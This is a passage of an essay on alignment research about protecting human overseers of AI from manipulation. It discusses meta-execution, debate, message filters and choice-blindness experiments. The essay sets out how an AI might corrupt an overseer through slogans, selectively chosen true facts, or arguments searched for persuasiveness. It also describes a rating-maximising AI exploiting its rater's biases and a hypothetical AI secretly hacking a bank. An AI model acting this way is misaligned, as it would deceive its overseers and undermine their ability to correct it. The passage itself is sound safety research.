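People can judge the same question by instinct and by reasoning, and each may catch the other's mistakes. The commenter cousin_it thinks instinct is safer. A grand theory of society might imply that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and a gut feeling that mass killing is wrong could stop the theorist from acting on it.

Dai replied that people's gut feelings were formed by a very narrow range of cases, and gave an example outside that range. A computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Dai asked whether it is all right to shut down the game, whether saving it first helps if nobody ever intends to resume it, and whether it matters if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game. Few people would trust their instinct on the last question. Never shutting the game down isn't safe either,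 because running it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

Dai agrees that reflection often goes wrong too, and came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other. When the two conflict, people feel confused, which is a useful warning. They get no warning if both are wrong in the same direction, which happens often when people reason towards what they already want to believe. People may also feel so sure of one that it overrides the other. Dai expects this check to stop many human manipulators but doubts that it would withstand a much more powerful search for weaknesses.

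A slogan can make it fail even without such a search. If a person's revulsion at killing depends on seeing the victims as people, a slogan that presents them as vermin removes the feeling that would have stopped cousin_it's theorist.

Millière is more optimistic about deliberation, arguing that it makes people far more resistant to manipulation than language models are. Suppose an employee gets a call from someone who claims to be a colleague locked out of critical files just before a deadline. She has a duty to help colleagues and a duty to follow the security rules. She can stop and think about which matters more, what would happen if she refused, and whether she could help in another way. According to Millière, the usual training on human preferences disposes a language model to respond in certain ways but doesn't give it a comparable ability to weigh one duty against another.

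An overseer could be much harder to trick than a language model and still have an ε far too high for her job. Millière also reports that deliberation can fail under time pressure, heavy mental load or emotional distress, or when people worry about how they appear to others. Fraudsters exploit these conditions, but a contractor rating hundreds of answers before the end of a shift may face some of them even if no attacker creates them.

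Careful thought also depends on the information available. If an attacker supplies accurate figures that all support a false conclusion, a conscientious overseer may check each one, find it true, and become more confident in that conclusion than a careless reader would.

### Slogans as attacks

Some attacks on human judgement may already be in everyday use. A slogan takes seconds to say and almost no effort to repeat, and the people it persuades will spread it themselves. If a slogan can lead ordinary people to support harm that they would otherwise reject, it is an attack with a very small C, and ordinary people are not (ε, C)-benign for any useful value of C.

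A speaker might justify violence against some group with an invented slogan such as "They would do it to you". At roughly one bit per letter, its 18 letters give it a complexity of about 18 bits. The 10⁸ random queries that Christiano feels fairly safe about would include any given 18-bit phrase about 380 times. If a phrase this short could corrupt a careful overseer, Christiano's estimate would be badly wrong.

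Six words probably can't do that on their own. Most people who read them on a screen would be unmoved. People hear real slogans repeatedly, often from friends or leaders, when they are already afraid and have heard many stories about what the enemy has done. The attack is then the whole campaign, so C has to cover the newspapers and rallies as well as the words. This raises the total cost, but the cost per person can stay very low. A $10 million campaign that reaches ten million people spends a dollar on each.

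People can find a slogan that works without understanding why it works. Politicians, advertisers and ordinary people try out huge numbers of phrases, and the ones that catch on get repeated. This process resembles a search for weaknesses, even if no one intended it. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* includes the related idea that human morality often comes from status games, which amplify random aspects of what people value, with frightening results. When repeating a phrase earns respect within a group, members have a reason to pass it on without examining it and to say something a little more extreme than the last speaker did.

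Dai suggests that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults may be cases of people exploiting weaknesses in other people. A participant in another online discussion observed that demagogues have used the same mass-media techniques for a century, because nobody can update human brains the way a company updates software after an attack. These examples are good evidence that many ordinary people can come to support terrible things, but weaker evidence that slogans were the cause, because fear, force and the prospect of gain often contributed too.

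Slogans are also a problem for the security game, because the game starts when the attacker begins to spend, and an overseer may have absorbed a slogan about some minority twenty years before anyone hired her. If the slogan would lead her to approve a plan that harms that minority, she could fail the condition even when C is zero, and she would sincerely report that nobody had ever tried to corrupt her.

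### When a changed mind is a malign one

Short, widely copied messages that are easy to produce have also changed people for the better. In 1787, British campaigners against the slave trade put the question "Am I not a man and a brother?" on medallions. So one can't tell from a slogan's form whether it is an attack.

Conduct is malign if it aims at outcomes that the people served would reject, so we have to decide whom an overseer serves before we can say whether she has been corrupted. An official in an English slave port, for example, might have read the medallion and begun to obstruct the trade. By this definition, his conduct was malign if he served only the town's merchants, although almost everyone today would say he was right, and benign if he also served the people on the ships.

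It also matters when the people the overseer serves judge the outcome. If a campaign persuades the whole public along with the overseer, nobody is left to reject the outcome. Using the public's preferences from before the campaign would solve this problem, but it would count nearly every successful moral reform as an attack.

A better test also covers how the change happened, and whether it would survive if the person learned how the message was made and what it left out. Someone persuaded by the medallion could learn everything about the campaign's methods and still believe that an enslaved man is a man. But a person who supports expelling a minority because of a long list of crimes by its members might reconsider on seeing an equally long list for the majority.

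The alignment researcher who doubted Dai's analogy proposed something similar for AI assistants. If a user receives a letter arguing for a philosophical view, the assistant could warn her that the letter looks one-sided, or that a different letter would convince her of the opposite, and ask whether she still wants to read it.

The reasoning behind this is sound. If a skilled persuader can convince the user of 90 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones, her being convinced is no evidence that a claim is true. If the persuader succeeds with only 30 per cent of false claims, her being convinced triples the odds that the claim is true. Dai replied that people are also liable to believe bad counterarguments, so the assistant could give the same warning about almost any letter, including an honest one. Reading the counterarguments might not be safe either.

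More recent work calls this kind of protection *cognitive security*. *Position: AI Development Should Prioritize Cognitive Security* (2026) defines it as protecting human cognitive processes from hazardous influence, so the definition depends on which influence counts as hazardous. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (2026), defines it as people's ability to maintain control over their beliefs and actions. One commenter replied that people can only influence their beliefs, and that mentors, friends and advertisers influence them too. The commenter thought it good for people to challenge one another, but wanted them to know and consent when they see material designed to change their beliefs. Another feared that there may be no equivalent of fact-checking for manipulation of values, because morality is still unsolved.

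Steinhardt expects more people to become vulnerable as AI improves, and in the worst case everyone. Many victims so far have been children, elderly people or people with existing mental health problems, but he points out that fraudsters also deceived a typical finance professional at the engineering firm Arup into sending them money. The employee made an honest mistake, so the case is good evidence that competent adults can be deceived, but it doesn't show that they can be turned against the people they serve.

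### How much harm AI persuasion might do

Dai and the same researcher also disagreed about how much these weaknesses matter compared with *intent alignment*, the problem of making an AI try to do what its users want. The researcher guessed that intent alignment was 100 times as likely as AI persuasion to be an existential problem, meaning one that could destroy humanity's future. If a failure of intent alignment had a 10 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe, persuasion would have a 0.1 per cent chance. Dai put the ratio between one and five, which would make the risk from persuasion 2 to 10 per cent on the same assumption.

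The researcher counted a catastrophe as due to persuasion only if solving persuasion, and changing nothing else, would have prevented it. Such a catastrophe would require that people choose to use AI for manipulation, that attack be easier than defence, and that the results be catastrophic. The researcher also expected to find between 10 and 300 other risks that looked about as plausible. Only one risk could be decisive in any given catastrophe, so each could have a probability of at most 1 in 10 to 1 in 300. A society that coordinated badly enough to let persuasion destroy it would probably have been destroyed by something else anyway.

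The researcher called these "very fake numbers" and admitted that if they had favoured working on persuasion, the researcher would probably have distrusted them rather than changed position. The numbers record two people's intuitions. The estimates also separate persuasion from intent alignment, although corrupting an overseer during training could cause intent alignment to fail. The low figure for persuasion leaves out this case, which is the important one for iterated amplification. An overseer can also do serious harm without ending civilisation, for example by approving the release of a dangerous model.

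A comment on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* asked for a plausible story of how each problem on the list would lead to catastrophe. The commenter argued that the longer people fail to come up with one, the more likely it is that the problem can safely be left unsolved. This is reasonable for problems that people can discover by thinking about them, but less convincing for weaknesses that introspection cannot reveal, because the people who look for them may share them. However, if believers in hidden weaknesses can explain away every failure to find one, their claim can never be refuted. They need tests that could prove them wrong, such as comparing what people say would influence them with what actually does.

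## Protecting overseers by splitting up what they see

If people can't find their own weaknesses, one way to protect an overseer is to keep dangerous messages away from her. *Meta-execution*, Christiano's main candidate for security amplification, does this by giving each piece of a message to a different copy of the overseer. It has to work even if nobody knows which messages are dangerous, because an attacker may be smarter than the defenders.

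### How meta-execution handles one sentence

The copies are software agents that imitate a person, and developers can start, duplicate and stop them at will. They communicate through *messages*, which contain text and pointers to other messages. A copy can mention a pointer or pass it on without knowing what is in the message it refers to.

Suppose somebody sends the sentence "The mayor is not playing solitaire". The first copy sees only a question such as "What should we do about message [1]?" Without opening [1], it asks another copy what kind of thing [1] is. That copy finds that [1] is a list of characters and asks others to group them into words. A separate copy then reads each word. By questioning these copies, others work out that [1] means that a person [2] is not doing an activity [3]. If another copy needs to know whether [3] is a kind of work, the copy that read "solitaire" can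 answer that it is a card game, without having read "mayor" or "not".

A copy can look at another message, create a new copy, question a copy, or give its own answer and stop. Questioning a copy leaves the original unchanged and produces a new copy that remembers the exchange. To keep the process finite, Christiano suggests giving the first copy a budget of, say, a billion operations. It must pass on part of this budget with every question, and a copy with no budget left must answer at once, though its answer can be a request for more.

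Handling a thousand-word message one word at a time would be too slow, so Christiano proposes splitting the message into sentences in one round and training a new assistant on the results. A later round can split the sentences into words.

The attacker still writes the original message but no longer decides exactly what each copy reads. Most copies read text written by other copies, which try not to write anything that would corrupt the reader.

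### Phrases, arguments and intuitions

Christiano tried the idea on three imaginary weaknesses. In one, a *magic phrase* such as "not playing solitaire" makes any copy that reads it behave badly. No copy in the example above read those three words together. But a copy might also fail by thinking of the phrase, for example if it received the letters one at a time, got as far as "not playing so", and guessed the rest.

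The copies can make this less likely by varying their wording at random. An attacker then has to engineer a situation in which the copies are likely to produce the phrase anyway. Suppose random wording reduces the chance to one in a million per sentence. A computation that handles 100,000 sentences still has nearly a 10 per cent chance of producing the phrase somewhere. But the failure is now rare and random, so reliability amplification may be able to correct it.

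Random wording can't help against a phrase as common as "one more". Christiano accepts this because he assumes the overseer is fairly secure to begin with. Random wording also does little against a slogan that works through its meaning. Rewording "They would do it to you" may spoil the rhythm, but the reader still gets the idea that the enemy would do the same.

An *unreasonably compelling argument* convinces people more than it should, so rewording doesn't help much either. Christiano would instead have the copies judge the argument in the abstract. One copy might decide how to check whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], while others check the details. Another would then read a record of these steps and judge whether they should have convinced anyone. Christiano considers an argument wrongly evaluated if the person who evaluated it would, after fully understanding how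 they did so, no longer think they should have been persuaded.

If the fault is in a single step, the copies can split that step further. An argument that also corrupts the review is harder to deal with. It convinces the reader, the record of the reader's reasoning convinces a reviewer, the record of that review convinces the next reviewer, and so on at every level. Further rounds of meta-execution would not stop it, so attacking the group could never be harder than finding one such argument.

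Christiano finds it very hard to think of a plausible example, and suspects that an argument that survives every review may be convincing for good reasons. But an argument built from selected facts could also survive, because its fault is what the attacker left out. The record of the reasoning contains no bad step, so a reviewer who sees only the record may have no way to notice the omission.

The last weakness is a *broken intuition*. People answer some questions immediately, in a way they can't explain or break down, and a few of these answers may be badly wrong. Christiano's example is someone who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and gives an irrational answer. Other copies could vary the details of the question to see whether the answer changes, look for reasons to distrust intuition in such cases, and treat the reaction as only one piece of evidence.

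None of this helps much if the intuition is wrong in every version of the question. Christiano doubts that anyone would then have grounds to call it a weakness, but optical illusions suggest otherwise. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, whatever the lines' colour or length. People know this is a mistake because they can measure the lines. A moral intuition may have no such independent check, so a persistent error would be hard to recognise, but it could still lead to outcomes that the people served would reject.

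### Making each piece simpler than the whole

Christiano also gave a mathematical reason to expect splitting to help. He hopes that the copies can break any complex query into strictly simpler ones until the pieces are too simple to split, and that all of those pieces are safe. No single copy would then see the whole of an attack complex enough to need splitting, and an attack on the group would have to be more complex than an attack on one member.

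In his measure of complexity, a query Q is simpler the higher its probability µ(Q) of coming up at random. Half the time, the random process picks some query and then picks one of the N subquestions that come up in answering it. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the queries that lead to the subquestion Q′, then

µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

The subquestion Q′ is simpler than the original query Q if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). This is certain when Q contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With N = 16, that fraction is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵. Someone who sees only the subquestion must therefore have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original query, which means each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original.

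"When did [a] happen?" does this easily. It might come from a question about whether [a] caused the Great Depression, whether [a] resulted from the Spanish flu, or many other questions. If 1,024 equally likely queries lead to it, it discards 10 bits and is at least 5 bits simpler than any of them. If only four do, it discards 2 bits, and the formula no longer guarantees that it is simpler. A subquestion such as "Is this forty-page argument sound?" has the same problem, because it contains nearly all of the original question.

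The condition guarantees only that the pieces are more common than the original query, and a common question can still be dangerous. For example, splitting could turn an elaborate query into a short one that happens to exploit a widespread prejudice. Christiano's argument therefore needs the separate assumption that every query too simple to split is safe.

### Skills that don't survive splitting

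Some abilities seem to require seeing the whole input. Dai's example is a person who learned to translate French by seeing thousands of phrases with their English equivalents. She can use this knowledge only by reading a sentence and letting a translation come to mind, so she can't explain to the copies how to translate a sentence in pieces.

Christiano accepted the example and proposed to split the task anyway. No copy would read the whole French sentence, so the translation would get worse. After enough rounds, the system might have no knowledge of French and could only recommend using a dictionary. In effect, the original overseer would have been replaced by an *impoverished overseer*, who can answer only the billion or so most common questions. Christiano hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still work out almost anything by reasoning, and could relearn skills such as French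 from outside sources.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argues that being helpful is a skill of the same kind. People use a lifetime of experience to guess what the person they are helping means, what that person would object to, and how to leave them in control, and they can't fully explain how they do it. If the copies see only fragments, the system may miss that a request is ambiguous and take it too literally. It could ask outside people to teach it what helpfulness involves, but long conversations might corrupt those people, and short questions wouldn't capture what they know.

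Christiano replied that many of these failures would be honest mistakes. Dai had imagined an AI that is told to make money and hacks into a bank without leaving a trace, not knowing that its user would object. Christiano calls this incompetence, and thinks an AI could avoid it fairly easily. The AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. The distinction is fair, but Christiano concedes much of Dai's point by drawing it, since a system that is secure because it sees so little may not understand people well enough to be useful.

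The same problem came up in discussion of *Prize for probable problems*. Dai argued that iterated amplification could be safe if it used small pieces, or match the best AI if it used large ones, but apparently not both. Christiano's answer narrowed what the method was meant to achieve. He said he was only trying to match particular training techniques, and that anyone who also wanted to learn from a potentially dangerous source, such as a human translator, would have to deal with that danger separately. For translation, he said, dealing with it would mean reasoning about human psychology, which is the difficulty that splitting was supposed to avoid.

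### When a group of harmless parts does harm

Langlois's prize-winning objection was that an attacker might control the group without corrupting any of its members. He argued that meta-execution, like a person, is Turing complete, so it could run any program. One message could hold the program's memory and another could record which step the program had reached. A particular group might not allow this, but Langlois pointed out that systems often become Turing complete by accident. In an attack called return-oriented programming, hackers who can't add their own code to a program make it run fragments of its existing code in an order they choose. A message might similarly lead the copies through a series of ordinary steps that together run the attacker's program.

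This doesn't prove such a message would be easy to find. A person can also refuse to follow harmful instructions, but only if she knows what they are for. William Saunders added that restricting what each copy sees may make an attack harder to detect, so the group could lose as much security as its members gain.

Yudkowsky makes a more general argument in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagines good people who each operate one part of a computer. If none of them understands what the computer is doing, their goodness doesn't affect the result, even if they are free to depart from the rules. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language.

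Christiano agreed that combining aligned agents doesn't automatically produce an aligned group. In his view, the group becomes misaligned when some part of the process starts optimising for the wrong thing, so he wants to begin with agents that don't do this and combine them without introducing it. But well-meaning copies could easily introduce it by asking two innocent-sounding questions, "What does the user want?" and then "What behaviour is best according to those values?" If the first answer is slightly wrong, he argued, the best way to achieve it might be to stop the user from interfering.

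Christiano would have the copies ask what they should do *given* their best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to check the guess and keep the user in charge. Even a request for toast needs this care, because the fastest way to make it may have side effects that nobody asked about. So the overseer has to know which questions are dangerous to ask, which Christiano admits takes more than common sense.

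In the discussion of *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, Dai doubted that anyone could show that meta-execution reasons as well as people would in ideal conditions. Tests might miss rare cases where the two differed, and for philosophical questions nobody knows what ideal reasoning would conclude. Christiano said he only had to show that the system is competent and helps people stay in control while they reflect however they like. He compared this to using a toaster built by an engineer less capable than himself. If he had watched the engineer build it and checked that it made toast, he would use it without a theory of how engineers think. The comparison is less reassuring for a system that learned from human behaviour, because nobody can watch it reach decisions the way Christiano could watch the engineer.

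Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution on its own can't work, although he still found the basic approach plausible. He had also told Dai that he had to lower his goals for security amplification because of one of Dai's comments. Even if some version works, he expects it to be hard to tell whether it makes the group more secure. It also wouldn't protect an overseer from the AI she is currently training, because she has to be able to judge that AI before the next round can start.

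### Experiments on splitting questions among people

Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people could judge an argument when each person saw only one step of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported this claim with smaller ones, each backed by quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to rebut them. Participants who had not read the review each estimated how likely one step was to hold. A claim passed only if all its steps passed.

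Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When participants judged the separate steps, the best scoring rule accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones. This rule rejected a step if the lowest estimates fell below 23 per cent, which nearly gave the most sceptical judge a veto.

However, Ought chose that rule after seeing the results, and the judges disagreed so much that other rules gave very different outcomes. A rule that required the 25th-percentile estimate to exceed 50 per cent accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones. The longer arguments also did not clearly do better than shorter ones that supported the main claim directly with quotations.

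In 8 of the 9 cases where a false claim passed, the judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Other statements in the review made this clear, such as that one of them had graduated from college, but these were scattered through a text about 5,000 characters long, and a rebuttal could quote only 200.

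The quotations were accurate but misleading without the surrounding text. Splitting an argument removes such context, so the result supports the worry about arguments built from selected facts. But the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, because Ought's own staff wrote the claims and nobody searched through thousands of versions for the most misleading one. The results also don't measure how likely anyone is to act malignly, because participants who accepted a false claim about a film made an honest mistake.

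*Solving math problems by relay* describes a trial in which people worked on mathematical problems for ten minutes each and passed their notes to the next person. One participant made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. At other times the participant spent the whole turn reading ten pages of notes. This suggests that splitting works much better for some tasks than others, but the trial tested problem solving and involved no attacker.

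Christiano experimented with meta-execution for part of a summer and became more optimistic about it. He also suggested a more direct test of security. Researchers would pick a simple idea, have a person play the part of the copies, and see whether the person could make decisions without encountering that idea, even when someone had written the inputs to try to bring it up. Neither Ought's experiment nor the relay tested this.

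### Filters on incoming messages

Another defence is to let an AI read messages before the overseer does. Christiano has described a future in which automated systems check most of his messages and tell him what effect each is meant to have. If a message relies on a false claim, they can explain the error, and if it contains a threat, they can help him follow the policy he had already chosen for threats.

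Dai asked how a filter would handle an attacker's AI that holds a normal conversation about philosophy while steering it towards a chosen conclusion. The filter could compare each message with what the supposed sender would naturally say. But if someone changed their mind in a way the filters hadn't predicted, their friends' filters might block them. Moral progress would then depend on what the filters predicted people would think.

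Christiano prefers to judge a message by its effect on the reader. Suppose an attacker generates several plausible replies and always sends the one that moves the reader furthest towards belief X. A filter as capable as the attacker can predict the same effect, and after a few such messages it should detect that they all move the reader towards X.

This works less well if X might be true. If honest messages about a balanced question favour X half the time, ten in a row will favour it in only one in 1,024 conversations. But if the evidence for X is so strong that nine in ten honest messages favour it, ten in a row will do so in 35 per cent of conversations. The filter has no access to the replies that the attacker discarded, so it may be unable to distinguish selection from good evidence. Christiano thinks this difficulty arises only when the right answer depends on information that other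 people have but the reader and the filter lack.

His argument also assumes that the filter is as capable as the attacker. This might hold for two people who use similar assistants. It is harder to arrange during training, when the new system being checked may be the most capable one available. If developers train the filter on human judgement, it may also share the weaknesses it is supposed to guard against.

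### AI systems that don't search for high ratings

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, would avoid giving an AI any reason to attack its overseer's judgement. Turner criticises designs in which one part of a system rates plans and another proposes them, but is designed only to get high ratings. Such a system searches for any plan that scores highly, including plans that confuse or manipulate the rater. Turner thinks this would happen even if the goal were as simple as planting flowers, and that giving the rater more time wouldn't help. Even if people had 5,000 years to assess each plan, some plan might impair their thinking and make them stop early and give it a very high score.

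Turner illustrates the alternative with two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, and the other wants to work hard and behave well. At first they act alike. But the first child works out that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that she unconsciously rates plans more highly if they involve the teacher, so he starts spending time at the gym. The second child may make mistakes, but he has no reason to look for flaws in his mother's judgement.

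This is good advice if developers know how to follow it. Turner doesn't object to training an AI on human ratings, as long as the AI comes to care about what the ratings are meant to measure. But the two children behave the same way until one is clever enough to exploit his mother, so good behaviour in training doesn't show which kind of AI the developers have made. And if the training process itself searches widely for answers that people rate highly, it can still find misleading ones and reward them.

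### Allowing for human errors in unknown places

More recent work aims for methods that tolerate some human error. Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, works on *scalable oversight*, ways for people to supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge unaided. In an interview with Tom Reed, he said he expected the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to combine some version of it with training in good character and a lot of monitoring.

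*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a leading method, *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judges, and the developers reward the systems accordingly. Like amplification, debate is a shortcut for a huge computation that would consult people at many points. Irving warns that if people are systematically biased, the full computation could be unsafe, and then even a perfect shortcut would be unsafe. One such bias could affect safety research itself, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

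*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. (This ε is a fraction of wrong answers, whereas the ε in (ε, C)-benign is a probability of malign action.) In a debate, Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions as unreliable, and whenever the debate reaches one of those, he answers it in place of the human. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions.

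Suppose ε is 1 per cent, and Alice has three independent arguments that a bridge is safe, each relying on a different 0.4 per cent of the questions. Bob can overturn two of them but not all three, so Alice wins. If she had only two arguments, she would lose even if the human had answered every question correctly.

A written list of everything Bob marks would be far too long to use. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob before the debate and asking it about each question, resetting it after each one so that it can't adapt. The developers would test the copy on a sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. But the frozen copy would have to work out its strategy for the whole debate in advance, which could be very hard.

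The result also depends on what the 1 per cent is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of all the questions people normally answer, the questions relevant to one bridge are such a small fraction that Bob can overturn the answers to all of them. Dai made this objection with an example from the theory of computation. If it is a percentage of only the questions that come up in debates, Bob can overturn fewer answers, but trained debaters may ask strange questions that people get wrong much more often than ordinary ones.

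Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers, which would give a partial check. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until the system stopped making progress, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". A value chosen this way shows how much error the work can tolerate, but the people answering the questions may be wrong more often than that.

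## Experiments on how well people know their own reasons

If people have weaknesses they cannot see, they should sometimes be wrong about why they made a choice. Psychologists can test this by changing one detail of a situation, measuring how much the change affects people's choices, and then asking them for their reasons.

### What people said had influenced them

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a study presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had made a difference, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look that suggested they found the question strange.

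In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Students who had learned that pair were more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

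People also reversed cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who was warm in one version and cold in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those in the second group denied that disliking the teacher had affected their ratings and said that these traits had made them dislike him.

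Other people said they were influenced by things that had no measurable effect on them. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had made the scene more moving. Students who had read the shorter version predicted much the same effect when they were shown the description.

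Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, by picking a cause that seems plausible. These explanations are often right, because plausible causes are often the real ones. But if Nisbett and Wilson are right, an overseer's sincere account of why she approved a plan may contain little that a colleague could not have guessed.

They also discuss an older experiment, from 1931, in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen a different hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had found to be useless.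 They all credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped. An attacker might similarly give the overseer a respectable argument to credit while persuading them by other means.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in general. They also admit that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and that the detail they changed may have been only one cause among several. In the detergent study, for example, if 10 per cent of students would have said "Tide" anyway, the word pairs made no difference to about half of those who said it, and a student who mentioned his mother may have been right.

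Ben Newell and David Shanks make a related criticism in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), a review of research on whether people are aware of what affects their choices. Shoppers may look at the stockings from left to right and prefer the latest pair if it seems no worse than the one before. Position then matters only because it sets the order, and a shopper who denies choosing by position is telling the truth. Newell and Shanks argue that a fair test of awareness must cover whatever drove the choice, be given soon afterwards, and be sensitive enough to detect knowledge that people hold without much confidence. Many well-known studies fail at least one of these requirements.

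### Swapped photographs

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no experimental programme was continuing the work of Nisbett and Wilson's article, although it was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies. They had developed a method that could catch a person giving a reason that could not be true. They used the term *choice blindness* for the failure to notice that the outcome of a choice is not the one intended.

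In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. The figure rises to at most 26 per cent if it includes every swap they might have noticed, even those they identified only after the experimenter had explained the trick. People who could look for as long as they liked detected somewhat more of the swaps than those who had two or five seconds, but people did not detect more when the faces were less similar.

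Some of the reasons must have been invented, because they cited a feature that only the wrong face had. A person who had picked a blonde might say that she liked the woman's dark hair. Other reasons described the original face, such as a mention of her smile when the woman in the photograph now being held was solemn. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones, so a colleague listening to one would have had little chance of spotting the problem.

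*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists replications in areas such as consumer choices, moral decisions and reports of symptoms. But preferring one stranger's face to another has no consequences, so people may not care enough to keep track of it. An overseer's judgements about right and wrong should be harder to replace.

### Reversed moral and political answers

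Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions by asking 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on a clipboard questionnaire from 1, "completely disagree", to 9, "completely agree". When people turned the page, a lightly glued strip stuck to the back of the board, revealing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail and internet traffic should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked people to read out and explain some of their answers, including both reversed ones.

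People noticed slightly under half of the reversals, including those they only said afterwards had felt wrong. Of the participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, as judged by three raters who did not know that view. People with more extreme answers noticed more often, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

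Because the experimenters explained the trick straight away, this study could not show whether anyone's opinion had changed. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, therefore waited a week. Their participants, 140 in one experiment and 232 in another, rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 on a tablet. The software moved two of the answers to the other side of the scale, and the experimenter then went through those two and two unaltered ones with each participant. Participants could press a button to change any answer that looked wrong. They rated the same statements on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week.

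People accepted about half of the altered answers in each experiment. Across all altered answers, including the corrected ones, opinions moved towards the false answer by about 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second, compared with unaltered answers. After a week, shifts of about 5 and 7 points remained. The table gives the percentage of answers that had crossed the midpoint, from agreement to disagreement or the reverse.

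| When people answered again | Accepted false answers | Corrected false answers | Unaltered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, minutes later | 73% | 10% | 11% |
| First experiment, a week later | 41% | 10% | 12% |
| Second experiment, minutes later | 67% | 6% | 13% |
| Second experiment, a week later | 47% | 8% | 17% |

The column for accepted answers exaggerates the effect, because people tended to accept false answers where their original opinion was less extreme and so closer to the midpoint. Combining the accepted and corrected answers gives a fairer comparison. A week later, about 26 per cent of all altered answers in the first experiment had crossed the midpoint, compared with 12 per cent of unaltered ones. In the second experiment, the figures were 27 and 17 per cent. The false feedback therefore changed the side people took in roughly 10 to 14 cases out of 100, which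 is a lot given that no one else argued for the change.

Strandberg and colleagues also asked a random half of their participants to explain each answer, and found that accepting a false answer shifted people's opinions more if they had argued for it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who had to explain themselves also corrected slightly more of the false answers, so those who still accepted them may have been easier to persuade. When the corrected answers are included, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift in each experiment, which could easily be chance. Among accepted answers, talking for longer made no clear difference either.

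People who did better on a short test of careful reasoning corrected more of the false answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not. An employer might therefore get some protection by choosing overseers who reason carefully, and less by choosing people who say they care about the subject. Whether the effect lasts may depend on the kind of choice. Strandberg and colleagues report that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found a shift in people's preferences for faces, but the shift had disappeared a week later.

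### Memory for earlier opinions

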